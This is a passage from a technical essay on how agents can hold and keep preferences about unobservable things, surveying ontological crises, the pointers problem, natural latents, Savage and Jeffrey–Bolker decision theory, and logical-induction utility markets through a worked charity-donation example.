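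Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹), with both sums over actions x

The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence summed over the columns of the matrices. The divergence measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, then discovers that there are five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. In the best of ten runs, φ matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and divided the new middle cell almost equally between the two old middle cells. The right end therefore keeps a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as one would hope. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the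 left, the new second cell would have a utility of 1 and the new middle cell about 0.5.

The procedure works less well with Alice's surveyors. Suppose each year's pair of reports is one observation, and the hidden state of the copying model is what the first surveyor writes. The total error is smallest when φ matches "the first surveyor writes nets" to "the nets arrive" with certainty. Alice's translated utility is then 1 whenever the first surveyor reports nets, although that surveyor is wrong 11% of the time according to the nets model. If she had written the copying model with the surveyors in the other order, her utility would depend on the second surveyor instead.

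The procedure also does not use the probabilities the agent assigned to the old states. Suppose the old model includes a Flying Spaghetti Monster that is either happy or unhappy forever and affects nothing, and the new model leaves it out. If φ assigns probability p to "happy", the error is −ln p − ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 1/2. The new state's utility is therefore halfway between the utilities of the two old states, even if the agent had been 90% sure the monster was happy.

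De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also requires both models to have the same actions and observations, and its search can stop at a local optimum.

### The pointers problem

The same difficulty arises when one agent tries to help another. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) starts, as Kosoy does, from the premise that people care about things they may never observe. These things are hidden variables in people's own models, and people care about the variables' actual values, not their own estimates of them.

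An AI system that learns only from a person's judgments can learn the wrong goal. In one of Wentworth's examples, the system shows a person pictures from various possible worlds, and the person judges which world is better. The person ranks a world low when the pictures include news of mass graves, but misses killings that no picture shows. From these rankings, the system infers that people want such killings kept out of the news.

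To do better, the system has to pursue the hidden variable itself, which Wentworth sees as a dilemma. If the system uses the person's model, it inherits that model's bad predictions, but if it uses a better model, the variable may not exist there. The pointers problem is to find what, if anything, in the world or in another model corresponds to a given hidden variable. Some variables, such as the happiness of ghosts, may correspond to nothing. Others probably correspond to something, since even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree gives information about other trees.

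Demski (2021) replies in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* that a hidden variable can be either a convenient tool for prediction or a claim about what exists. People talk about depression as if it were a single hidden cause, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. If people could think of depression only as a single cause, and an AI system modelled only the symptoms, the system should still be able to help them get rid of depression, not just convince them that it is gone. Going back to their model would waste the system's better understanding.

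Demski doubts that translation is the right answer, because there may be no good translation. He proposes that people instead ask, within their own model, whether they believe the system's estimates track the true value of the variable. They can believe this of a system that knows more than they do, just as a patient can trust an expert psychiatrist's diagnosis over their own.

Alice can apply this test using her nets model. She believes that the first surveyor's report has a correlation of 0.77 with the arrival of nets. A system that combines both reports has a correlation of 0.87, so she should prefer it, even if it contains no variable for nets. A system that forges both reports at random can match her estimate perfectly if she doesn't suspect forgery, but its correlation with the nets is 0. The test gives the right answers here only because Alice's model is right about the surveyors.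 If they were copying, she would still trust the combined reports just as much.

A person's own model may also give no clear guidance. Demski imagines people who say they value honesty, diligence and family loyalty because their ancestors' ghosts want them to, and who then learn that there are no ghosts. They might keep all of these values, drop them all, or keep only the ones they would have reached anyway. We might be able to predict their reaction, but they might not trust it and might want help to think it through first. If we used a formula to match old states with new ones, we would be making the decision for them.

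### Variables that other models must share

Sometimes no decision is needed, because every model that predicts well must contain the variable in some form. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that guarantee this. We split the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A hidden variable *mediates* between them if they are independent once we know its value. It is *redundant* if we can work out its value from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Temperature comes close for a gas at equilibrium, because we can measure it in any one region and, once we know it, distant regions are nearly independent.

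Their first theorem shows that any variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂ determines any redundant variable. This is because the mediating variable must contain everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, which includes any redundant variable.

The second theorem concerns two agents who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, each with a hidden variable that mediates. The first agent can guarantee that its variable is a function of the second's, whichever mediating variable the second uses, if and only if its own variable is a natural latent. The "if" follows from the first theorem. For the "only if", X₁ itself always mediates, since nothing remains uncertain about X₁ once we know it, and X₂ mediates for the same reason. The second agent could use either one as its hidden variable, so the guarantee holds only if X₁ and X₂ each determine the first agent's variable. The copying model, for example,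 uses X₁, the first surveyor's report, as its hidden variable.

Both theorems have approximate versions. Measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits, so that a fair coin has 1 bit. If mediation fails by at most ε_med bits, and either part of the data leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about the redundant variable, then the mediating variable leaves at most

ε_med + 2ε_red

In the nets model, the reports are independent given the nets, so ε_med is 0. One report leaves 0.51 bits of uncertainty about the nets, so the bound is 1.02 bits. There is only 1 bit of uncertainty about the nets to begin with, so the theorem guarantees nothing here.

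Now suppose there are eighteen surveyors, each as reliable as before and independent given the nets, and let X₁ and X₂ be the reports of nine each. Nine reports leave about 0.008 bits of uncertainty about whether the nets arrived, so the bound falls to about 0.016. Any model that makes the same predictions, and has a hidden variable explaining why the two groups agree, must contain almost all the information Alice needs to tell whether they did. Even a model in which the second group copies the first has to represent the first group's reports, and the majority of those reports is almost always correct.

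The guarantee is limited because the observations already nearly determine any redundant variable. It covers a utility function that the agent could almost calculate from what it sees, but not one that depends on the monster. It also can't establish what the shared variable means. If the eighteen surveyors colluded each year on what to write, the same theorem would apply to their joint decision. Alice would find the variable in both models, but in one of them it would have nothing to do with nets.

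Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* extends the idea to many hidden variables at once. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains it with an information desk whose clerks keep answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to keep the total amount of fetched text small, so it helps to put shared information in a notebook of its own.

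The cost can't be lower than the entropy of the answers. A system that reaches this minimum for every set of questions is a *perfect* condensation. Eisenstat proves that any two perfect condensations of the same data agree: for any set of tags, the notebooks that carry all of those tags, with or without others, together hold the same information in both systems. Nearly perfect systems agree approximately, and what one keeps in a single notebook may be spread over several neighbouring notebooks in the other.

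With only two surveyors, the costs in bits are:

| Shared notebook | First report | Second report | Both reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the nets arrived | 1.51 | 1.51 | 2.02 |
| The first report | 1.00 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Minimum possible | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.72 |

No system here can be a perfect condensation, because each report alone would have to determine the contents of the shared notebook, and reports that disagree a fifth of the time determine nothing in common. The theorem therefore gives Alice no reason to expect another good model to include the nets. With nine surveyors in each group, a notebook about the nets exceeds the minimum by about 0.008 bits for either group, so condensation and natural latents lead to the same conclusion.

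Demski notes that some data have no perfect condensation, not even an approximate one. The theory also leaves out how long the clerk takes to work out an answer, although a real agent might choose its variables mainly to save time.

### Preferences about events

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) had already argued that the problem begins with what we take utility to be a function of. He criticises a view he calls *reductive utility*, in which a possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe and utility is a computable function of such worlds. If Alice cares about nets, her utility function must include a way to detect nets from arrangements of particles, and she has to rebuild it whenever her theory of physics changes.

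Demski would instead attach preferences to events, meaning anything the agent can think about, as the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms allow. The agent can then have preferences about nets as directly as about particles, since it infers both from experience. It must value events consistently, which means that an event's value is the average value of the ways it could happen, weighted by their probabilities, but it doesn't need to be able to describe any world completely. If nets are worth 1 and no nets 0, then "both surveyors report nets" is worth 0.984.

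When Alice learns a new theory, she can keep the event "the nets arrive" and add the new theory's events. She then has to decide how probable it is that the nets arrive given each new event. If the new theory is the copying model, she can't work this out from the reports, so she has to rely on the part of her prior that no prediction tests. Demski's approach lets her go on caring about nets, but it doesn't establish how the nets relate to the reports.

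It also allows preferences that no computable function of worlds can express. Suppose an agent gets 10 for pressing a button on any day it likes and −10 if it never does. A program that reads the world's history day by day can never conclude that the agent will not press it. Kosoy's continuity condition excludes this preference for the same reason. But the agent can still have an expected utility and update it. If it assigns probability 0.2 to never pressing the button and 0.8/2ᵗ to pressing it on day t, its expected utility starts at 6. After three days without a press, it is about −3.3.

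### Keeping a utility function

In a review of Demski's essay, Kosoy agreed that changes of model are a real problem but thought the essay only hinted at a solution. A full theory would have to specify the language in which the agent describes events and how observations change their values, and then prove that the resulting agent behaves well. Kosoy also doubted that uncomputable preferences matter much and gave a version of the button example that defeats Demski's agent. Suppose the world picks a random program at the start, and the button goes down on day n if the program halts after n steps. We can calculate the probabilities for any finite number of days, but no program can calculate the probability that the button ever goes down.

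Kosoy has suggested two ways to keep a utility function through a change of model. One, from a review of Wentworth's essay, is to start with a basic model that contains the variables the agent cares about but leaves many of their probabilities open. Every later hypothesis has to include a map from its states to those of the basic model, and its rewards come from that map. For Alice, the basic model would include whether the nets arrived. She could not adopt the copying model until she had added a rule for which of its states contain nets. This avoids de Blanc's search for a translation, but she could choose among many such rules without changing the model's predictions. Kosoy acknowledges that it is unclear what guarantees an agent can have when its hypotheses make the same predictions but use different rules.

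The other is infra-Bayesian physicalism, the theory behind physicalist superimitation. It makes utility depend on which computations the universe runs and what results they give. Roughly, a universe runs a computation if its physical state would have been different had the computation given a different result. A theory of particles and a theory of fields can both imply that the universe runs the computation corresponding to someone's thoughts, so the agent can use the same utility function under both theories without translating it.

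The price is the *monotonicity principle*: running an additional computation can never make the world worse. In this framework, a hypothesis can imply that the universe runs a certain computation, but it can't rule out that the universe runs others as well. The agent also judges its policies by the worst case that the hypothesis allows. Suppose there are only two possible computations, a happy life worth 1 and a miserable life worth −1, and their values add. The agent has to value each situation as if the worst possible addition to it were also running:

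| Computations known to run | Intended value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −1 |
| Miserable life | −1 | −1 |
| Happy life | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

At worst, adding the miserable life changes nothing, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. The agent can still prefer that a life go well rather than badly, for example by valuing a happy life at 2 and a miserable one at 1, because these are different results of a computation that runs either way. But it can't rank any life below no life at all. Kosoy thinks it's unclear whether the theory is a reasonable description of human values. The principle allows Alice's wish to save people from malaria but rules out a wish to spare someone an existence of nothing but pain.

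## Rational choice without feedback about utility

When Demski said that we can talk about rational agency without feedback about utility, he had in mind the theory that Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage studied the conditions that a rational agent's preferences must satisfy if it chooses before it knows what will happen. He proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy these conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. He did not study how an agent learns whether its choices have worked.

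### Savage's theory

Savage divides a decision into three parts. A *state* specifies everything the agent is unsure of, a *consequence* is a result the agent cares about, and an *act* assigns a consequence to every state. In Alice's case, the charity delivers its nets in one state and leaves them in the warehouse in the other. The act of giving to the charity leads to a protected village in the first state and an unprotected one in the second. Giving to the hospital leads to a better-equipped ward in both.

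Savage's axioms require that the agent can compare any two acts and that its preferences among acts are never circular. It must also obey the *sure-thing principle*: if two acts have the same consequences in some states, the agent's preference between them must depend only on their consequences in the other states. For example, if two charities would both waste Alice's money in a year of civil war, the danger of war shouldn't affect which of them she prefers.

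Two more axioms are meant to separate beliefs from values. The agent must rank consequences in the same order whatever the state, and the size of a prize must not affect which event it would rather bet on. If Alice would rather win a bicycle in the delivery state than in the warehouse state, she must also prefer to win a car in the delivery state. The other axioms are more technical. One requires that the agent can divide the states very finely, for instance by adding the results of a long series of coin tosses to the description of each state.

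*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives a short statement of Savage's theorem. For an agent that satisfies the axioms, there is exactly one probability measure P, and a bounded utility function u, such that the agent likes act f at least as much as act g exactly when

Σ P(s) · u(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s) · u(g(s)), summed over states s

The utility function is unique except for its zero point and its unit.

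The axioms don't involve anything the agent observes after it acts. They use the consequence f(s) only as something the agent can compare with other consequences in advance. So whether Alice's preferences satisfy the axioms doesn't depend on whether she ever finds out where the nets went. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't guarantee that P is accurate. Alice could be 99% sure that a charity delivers its nets, when it has never delivered one, and still satisfy every axiom.

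The theory requires Alice to have preferences about bets that nobody could settle. To find out which state she thinks is more likely, we ask in which state she would rather receive a prize. If nobody can find the nets, nobody can award the prize, but Alice can still judge which bet she would prefer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers think of a preference as a judgment that explains a person's choices but is distinct from them. We need this interpretation for an agent with hidden utility, because many of the choices that would reveal its beliefs can never take place.

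### When the value of a consequence depends on the state

Savage's P is unique only because he gives each consequence the same utility in every state. Suppose we drop this convention and write u(s, c) for the utility of consequence c in state s. We can then replace P with any other probabilities Q that are positive in the same states, as long as we also replace u with

v(s, c) = u(s, c) · P(s) / Q(s)

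In every state, Q(s) · v(s, c) equals P(s) · u(s, c), so the expected utility of every act stays the same.

Two versions of Alice agree about every possible act. For both, a gift to the charity is worth 0 if the nets stay in the warehouse.

| | Even odds | Confident of delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of delivery | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Charity gift, delivery state | 1 | 0.625 |
| Hospital gift, delivery state | 0.4 | 0.25 |
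| Hospital gift, warehouse state | 0.4 | 1 |
| Expected utility, charity | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected utility, hospital | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The confident Alice is surer of the charity, but a gift to the hospital matters four times as much to her when the nets are in the warehouse. Savage's axioms don't rule her out. They require her to rank consequences in the same order in both states, and multiplying all the utilities in a state by a positive number doesn't change their order.

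We can't tell the two Alices apart by watching how they respond to evidence. A letter multiplies the probability of each state by the same factor for both, so they still agree after every letter. If photographs arrive, the Alice with even odds values the charity at 0.75 and the hospital at 0.4. The confident Alice values them at about 0.58 and 0.31, in the same ratio.

We could instead ask the two Alices to forecast the letter. With the original letters, the Alice with even odds expects photographs with probability 0.6, and the confident Alice expects them with probability 0.78. But if the letters carried no information about the nets, the two forecasts would agree too, and we would have to ask each Alice directly what she believes about the nets.

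*An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) develops an older proposal by Edi Karni and David Schmeidler for separating belief from value. The agent has a second set of preferences, over lotteries that assign stated probabilities to combinations of a state and a prize. For example, Alice might compare two lotteries. The first gives a hospital gift in a world where the nets arrived. The second gives a charity gift, with an even chance of being in that world or in one where the nets did not arrive. Her beliefs about the charity play no part in these comparisons, so we can infer her utilities from them. We can then work out her probabilities from her preferences among ordinary acts, except for states in which she is indifferent between all the prizes.

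Alice doesn't need this method, since she knows how confident she is. The difficulty is for an observer, such as an AI system inferring her goals from her choices. If the system assumes the confident Alice thinks the odds are even, it will still predict all her choices correctly. But if it then learns for certain that the nets are in the warehouse, it will estimate that a hospital gift is worth 0.4 to her instead of 1.

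### Jeffrey and Bolker's theory

Savage also requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of consequences to states. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of an act that causes a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. Alice would have to rank an act that hangs the charity's nets over the beds in the state where the nets are still in the warehouse. Later theorists have weakened this requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mentions a 2018 result by Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu, who obtained essentially the same theorem with only two acts that each have the same consequence in every state.

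Richard Jeffrey avoided such acts altogether by attaching preferences, probabilities and utilities to the same objects, namely propositions such as "the nets arrive" or "I give to the charity". Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains the theory and compares it with Savage's. The utility of a proposition, which Jeffrey called its *desirability*, is the expected utility of the world given that the proposition is true. If A and B can't both be true, then

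U(A or B) = [P(A) · U(A) + P(B) · U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose A has probability 0.2 and is worth 10, while B has probability 0.3 and is worth 0. Then "A or B" is worth (0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 0) / 0.5 = 4. If the agent learned that one of them is true, it would give A a probability of 0.4 and expect a value of 0.4 × 10 = 4.

The agent must be able to rank all the propositions it considers possible, and the ranking must be continuous in a certain sense. The two most important further axioms are *averaging* and *impartiality*. Averaging requires "A or B" to lie between A and B in the ranking. Impartiality concerns a test of whether two equally good propositions are equally probable. Suppose A and B are both worth 10, and C, which excludes both, is worth 0 and has probability 0.2. If A has probability 0.2, "A or C" is worth 5. If B has probability 0.6, "B or C" is worth 7.5. The agent's preference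 for "B or C" shows that it thinks B is more probable than A. The axiom requires this test to give the same result on whether A and B are equally probable, whichever C we use.

Bolker also assumes that every proposition divides into more detailed ones. In Broome's example, a person who goes for a swim may or may not get cramp, and a swimmer with cramp may or may not drown. There is no final consequence whose value is independent of the agent's beliefs. "The nets arrive" likewise divides into cases where families use the nets and cases where they sell them. So even a perfect report from a surveyor would not show Alice her utility, but would only replace one expectation with a better-informed one.

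Preferences determine probabilities less tightly in this theory than in Savage's. If we set the value of a proposition that is certain to be true at 0, we can replace U and P with

U′ = aU / (cU + 1) and P′ = P · (cU + 1)

for any positive a, and any c that keeps cU + 1 positive for every proposition. The ranking doesn't change. In the earlier example, let "neither A nor B" have probability 0.5 and be worth −4, so that the overall average is 0. Taking a = 1 and c = 0.1 gives:

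| Proposition | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 10 | 0.4 | 5 |
| A or B | 0.5 | 4 | 0.7 | 2.86 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.5 | −4 | 0.3 | −6.67 |

The new numbers are acceptable as long as everything the agent considers possible is worth more than −10. An agent described by P′ and U′ has the same preferences as one described by P and U, but thinks A is twice as likely and half as good.

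As Broome explains, the probabilities become unique if utility has no upper or lower limit, because c must then be 0. By the formula for P′, c must also be 0 if we know the agent's probability for one proposition whose utility is not 0. For example, suppose Alice regards photographs as good news and we know that she gives them a probability of 0.6. Her preferences then determine all her other probabilities, even for things that nobody could observe, but they don't show whether her beliefs about those things are right.

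Desirability measures how good a proposition would be as news, which is not always a good guide to action. Broome discusses a game in which you and your twin each choose to act nicely or nastily. You each get 5 if you are both nice and 1 if you are both nasty. If only one of you is nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets 0. Suppose there is a 90% chance that your twin, who thinks like you, will make the same choice. "I act nicely" then has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and "I act nastily" has a desirability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But your choice doesn't influence your twin's, and whatever your twin does, you get more by being nasty.

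Broome concludes that the theory works well as an account of value, even if it needs correcting as an account of choice. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* also notes that the framework can accommodate causal decision rules, which count only what an act brings about. An agent that never observes its utility can't compare the two kinds of rule by trying them, so it has to choose between them by argument.

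### Norms that need no feedback

An agent can be rational without having a preference between every pair of options. Following Jeffrey, most decision theorists require only that its preferences be *coherently extendible*, which means that the gaps could be filled without creating a contradiction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For example, Alice may have no view on whether a happy monster matters more than a protected village, as long as she could adopt one without contradicting her other preferences.

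Her existing opinions still constrain how she should respond to evidence. Suppose she can read another donor's letter from the charity before she makes this year's gift. She starts with even odds, and photographs are again three times as likely if the charity delivers. She has four possible plans:

| After photographs | After a plain letter | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Hospital | 0.61 |
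| Charity | Charity | 0.50 |
| Hospital | Hospital | 0.40 |
| Hospital | Charity | 0.29 |

If she updates by Bayes' rule, she will value the charity at 0.75 after photographs and at 0.125 after a plain letter. The hospital is worth 0.4, so she will want to follow the best plan in both cases. If she instead dismissed every plain letter as a clerical error, she would always give to the charity and lose 0.11 in expectation compared with the best plan. She can discover this mistake without any news of the nets, because she can calculate the loss from her own prior.

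She should give up at most the same 0.11 to read the letter. She should give up nothing for information that couldn't change her choice, even if it would improve her predictions. Suppose photographs came with probability 0.55 if the charity delivered and 0.45 if it didn't. Her probability of delivery would then move to 0.55 if photographs came and 0.45 if they didn't. Both are above 0.4, so she would give to the charity either way. If no observation bears on the nets, she has no reason to give up anything to investigate them.

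We might still ask why Alice should maximise expected utility when she will never see the total utility. One traditional answer is that, over many independent choices, the total is very likely to be close to the sum of the expected utilities. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, objects that a good series of choices can include bad ones, and that no finite series guarantees a good total. The traditional answer is even weaker in Alice's case, because the results of her gifts are not independent. If the charity either always delivers or never does, a hundred gifts will achieve either 100 or nothing, even though the expected total is 50.

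Easwaran instead takes probabilities and utilities as given and uses them to justify preferences about a single choice. He starts from cases where one act is clearly better than another, then adds rules for when two acts are equally good. Alice might apply this kind of argument to a gift to the charity, which is worth 1 in the delivery state and 0 in the warehouse state. She thinks the two states are equally likely, so an act worth 0.5 less in the delivery state and 0.5 more in the warehouse state would be just as good. That act is worth 0.5 in both states, while the hospital is worth only 0.4 in both. She should therefore prefer the charity, whether she gives once or a hundred times.

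### Logical induction

Savage's and Jeffrey's agents have to be perfectly coherent, which could take unlimited computing power. If the 87,653rd digit of π is provably a 7, the laws of probability require an agent to be as sure of this as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has had no time to calculate the digit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) proposes a weaker standard that a computer program can meet.

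The agent's probabilities serve as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, and the agent must buy and sell shares at the prices it sets. A slow *deductive process* publishes more theorems every day. *Traders* follow the prices and place orders, and each trader's computing time on day *n* is at most polynomial in *n*.

On any day, we can calculate what a trader's holdings would be worth in every world consistent with the theorems published so far. The trader *exploits* the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.5 forever, a trader can buy a share every day. Once the proof appears, every share is worth 1, and the trader gains another 0.5 each day. A *logical inductor* is a market that no trader of this kind can exploit.

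A trader can exploit a market even if the deductive process never proves or refutes any sentence it bets on. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine two such sentences, priced at 0.2 and 0.3. A trader buys ten shares in each for a total of 5. The deductive process then proves that at least one of the sentences is true, without establishing which. The shares are now worth at least 10 in every world consistent with what has been proved, so the trader has gained at least 5. If it can keep making such trades indefinitely, it exploits the market.

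Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program that meets the standard. They also prove that the prices in any logical inductor converge, and that the limiting prices form a coherent probability distribution. If the axioms can neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price can't converge to 0 or 1. If it converged to 0, for example, a trader could buy one share when the price fell below 1/2, another when it fell below 1/4, and so on. The trader would never spend more than 1 in total, but would own an unlimited number of shares in a sentence that might be true.

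The program is far too slow to use. These guarantees also concern only the long run, so the market would still be a logical inductor if we set every price to 0 on the 23rd day.

### A market in shares of utility

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski proposes replacing the agent's utility function with a quantity that such a market estimates. In his sketch of how this might work, a share of utility pays whatever the utility turns out to be, and contracts that depend on an action give the expected utility of taking it. The traders' initial amounts of money serve as the agent's prior. Traders who are often inconsistent lose their money and therefore their influence on prices.

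If the agent receives rewards, the shares can pay them out gradually. If it receives none, the shares never pay out, but traders can still buy and sell them. Demski compares them to collector's items, which have a price even though they produce no income. He argues that trade would make the prices more coherent over time even then.

For example, suppose the price of a proposition A is 0.4. Traders value utility at 10 if A is true and at 0 if it is false, but a plain share of utility sells for 6. A contract that pays the utility if A is true, and nothing otherwise, costs 0.4 × 10 = 4. A trader can assemble one by buying ten shares in A for 4 and agreeing to pay 10 for a share of utility if A is true. The matching contract for A being false costs 0.6 × 0 = 0.

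Together, the two contracts pay as much as a plain share. A trader can buy both contracts for 4 and sell a plain share for 6. The payout from the contracts covers what the trader owes on the share, so the trader keeps the difference of 2 whatever the utility is, even if nobody ever learns it.

Trades like this push the prices towards Jeffrey's averaging formula, but many sets of prices satisfy it. With the price of A still at 0.4, we could have:

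| Utility if A is true | Utility if A is false | Plain share | Certain profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 15 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 110 | 100 | 104 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 |

Trade therefore can't correct the overall level of utility, which is harmless by itself because adding 100 to everything doesn't affect any choice. But the last row is just as coherent as the others, and an agent with those prices would try to make A false instead of true. Without payments, no trader can make a certain profit from this reversal.

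The logical induction criterion gives nearly the same result. Garrabrant and colleagues define expectations for quantities between 0 and 1, so we divide the utilities by 10, and the certain profit becomes 0.2. Once the deductive process has proved that the two contracts add up to a plain share, a trader can make the trade every day. If the prices stay the same, it gains 0.2n after n days in every consistent world. Its gains have no upper limit and it risks nothing, so it exploits the market, which means a logical inductor can't keep such prices forever. Garrabrant and colleagues prove more generally that if one quantity is provably the sum of two others, the gap between its expectation and the sum of their expectations shrinks to zero.

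A trader that merely thinks utility is too cheap can lose without limit, so it doesn't exploit the market. Suppose a plain share costs 0.4, and the axioms never rule out any utility between 0 and 1. If the trader buys a share every day, it gains 0.6 a day in worlds where the utility is 1 but loses 0.4 a day in worlds where it is 0. Here the criterion only keeps the price from converging to 0 or 1, by the argument about undecided sentences.

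The lamp agent's probability of 0.8 that an M1 has a good effect is like such a price. Traders can make the agent combine it correctly with the probability that the machine is an M1. But if the agent had started with 0.3, traders would have enforced that figure in the same way.

The criterion also gives less protection than the example suggests. A trader that finds the mistaken price on only one day earns 0.2 once, which doesn't count as exploitation. If the agent makes its most important decision on that day, it may rely on incoherent prices and still satisfy the criterion.

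Demski acknowledges that an agent of this kind can be coherent and still make the same mistake forever. Suppose the agent in his button example also gains something each day by waiting. It may put off pressing the button every day, confident that it will do so later, and never press it. Logical induction doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about questions that no finite computation can settle. Demski thinks people might reasonably object to such a system, and he would like to find a kind of feedback that prevents this behavior.

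### Is hidden utility idle?

Kosoy's doubt about the Flying Spaghetti Monster is justified if the agent can't affect the monster, because caring about it then makes no difference to the agent's choices. But an agent may believe that its actions affect something it can never observe. The lamp agent, for example, decides whether to unplug the machine by weighing the possible effects on the person in the sealed room. Its concern for the person influences this decision even though the concern is untestable. If the agent cared only about things it could observe, it would not consider the person.

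Unobservable rewards also seem reasonable for Kosoy's robot bodyguard. Suppose the person survives with probability 0.9 if the robot blocks the bullets and 0.2 if it does not. The person's life is worth 1, and the robot's future service is worth 0.3. Blocking the bullets is then worth 0.9, while staying out of the way is worth 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. To make this comparison, the robot has to assign different rewards to states in which it is dead, depending on whether the person survived. Kosoy concedes that we can allow such rewards if we give up on learnability, and hopes for a compromise that requires somewhat less than Bayes-optimality and guarantees somewhat less than learnability.

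The bodyguard's case is also easier than the monster's. The robot can't observe what happens after its own death, but it can study what happened after other robots blocked bullets and make the modest assumption that its own case would be similar. An agent has no comparable evidence about what would please the monster, because nobody has ever observed it.

### Is the standard empty?

Any behaviour is optimal for some utility function. This was Kosoy's objection to semi-instrumental rewards, and it applies to Savage's theory too. If we can choose the utility function after seeing what the agent does, we can never call the agent irrational.

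The objection is especially serious if we treat preferences as basic, as Savage did. Easwaran points out that, on the orthodox view, having certain probabilities and utilities means having preferences that match them. If someone's preferences don't match the numbers we calculated, we calculated the wrong numbers, and the person has made no mistake. Easwaran's own approach avoids this result because it treats probabilities and utilities as more basic than preferences, so preferences can fail to match them.

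The standard constrains an agent that already has a utility function and a prior. Only one of Alice's four plans for responding to the letter is optimal given her own beliefs and values. She can't defend giving to the charity only after plain letters by pointing out that someone with other values would do so. An observer who sees only her gifts can't criticise her on these grounds. Armstrong and Mindermann found this limit on what an observer can infer, but it doesn't prevent Alice from checking her own plans.

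Kosoy would restrict the agent to instrumental rewards, and suggests that being optimal for one of these is a stronger condition. But the condition excludes no policy unless we also rule out constant rewards, because a constant reward is continuous and affine, and every policy is optimal for it. The restriction to instrumental rewards also excludes the hidden utilities that Savage's theory can handle.

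### What nobody has proved

Kosoy also objected that no theorem shows that an agent built according to Demski's proposal would behave well. Logical induction supplies some of what Kosoy asked for: a formal language, a way for the agent to revise its estimates, and proofs that these estimates become coherent. But Garrabrant and colleagues note that their algorithm doesn't make decisions, and most of what an agent would need for that is still missing.

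Even when shares of utility pay out, the agent gets feedback only about the action it takes, as Demski notes. Suppose the market values a gift to the hospital at 0.4 and undervalues a gift to the charity at 0.2. Alice gives to the hospital every year, so every contract that depends on a gift to the charity lapses. Traders who know the charity is better never get paid for knowing it, and the price can stay at 0.2. Demski thinks an agent could still learn to act well under certain assumptions, or that people could supply feedback about the actions it didn't take.

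Neither remedy is available if the agent gets no feedback about utility, because the contracts would pay nothing even if Alice gave to the charity. A theorem for that case could show that she avoids guaranteed losses and that her choices fit her estimates. It would need an assumption linking the nets to something she can observe before it could show that her gifts do almost as much good as those of someone who knew where the nets were.
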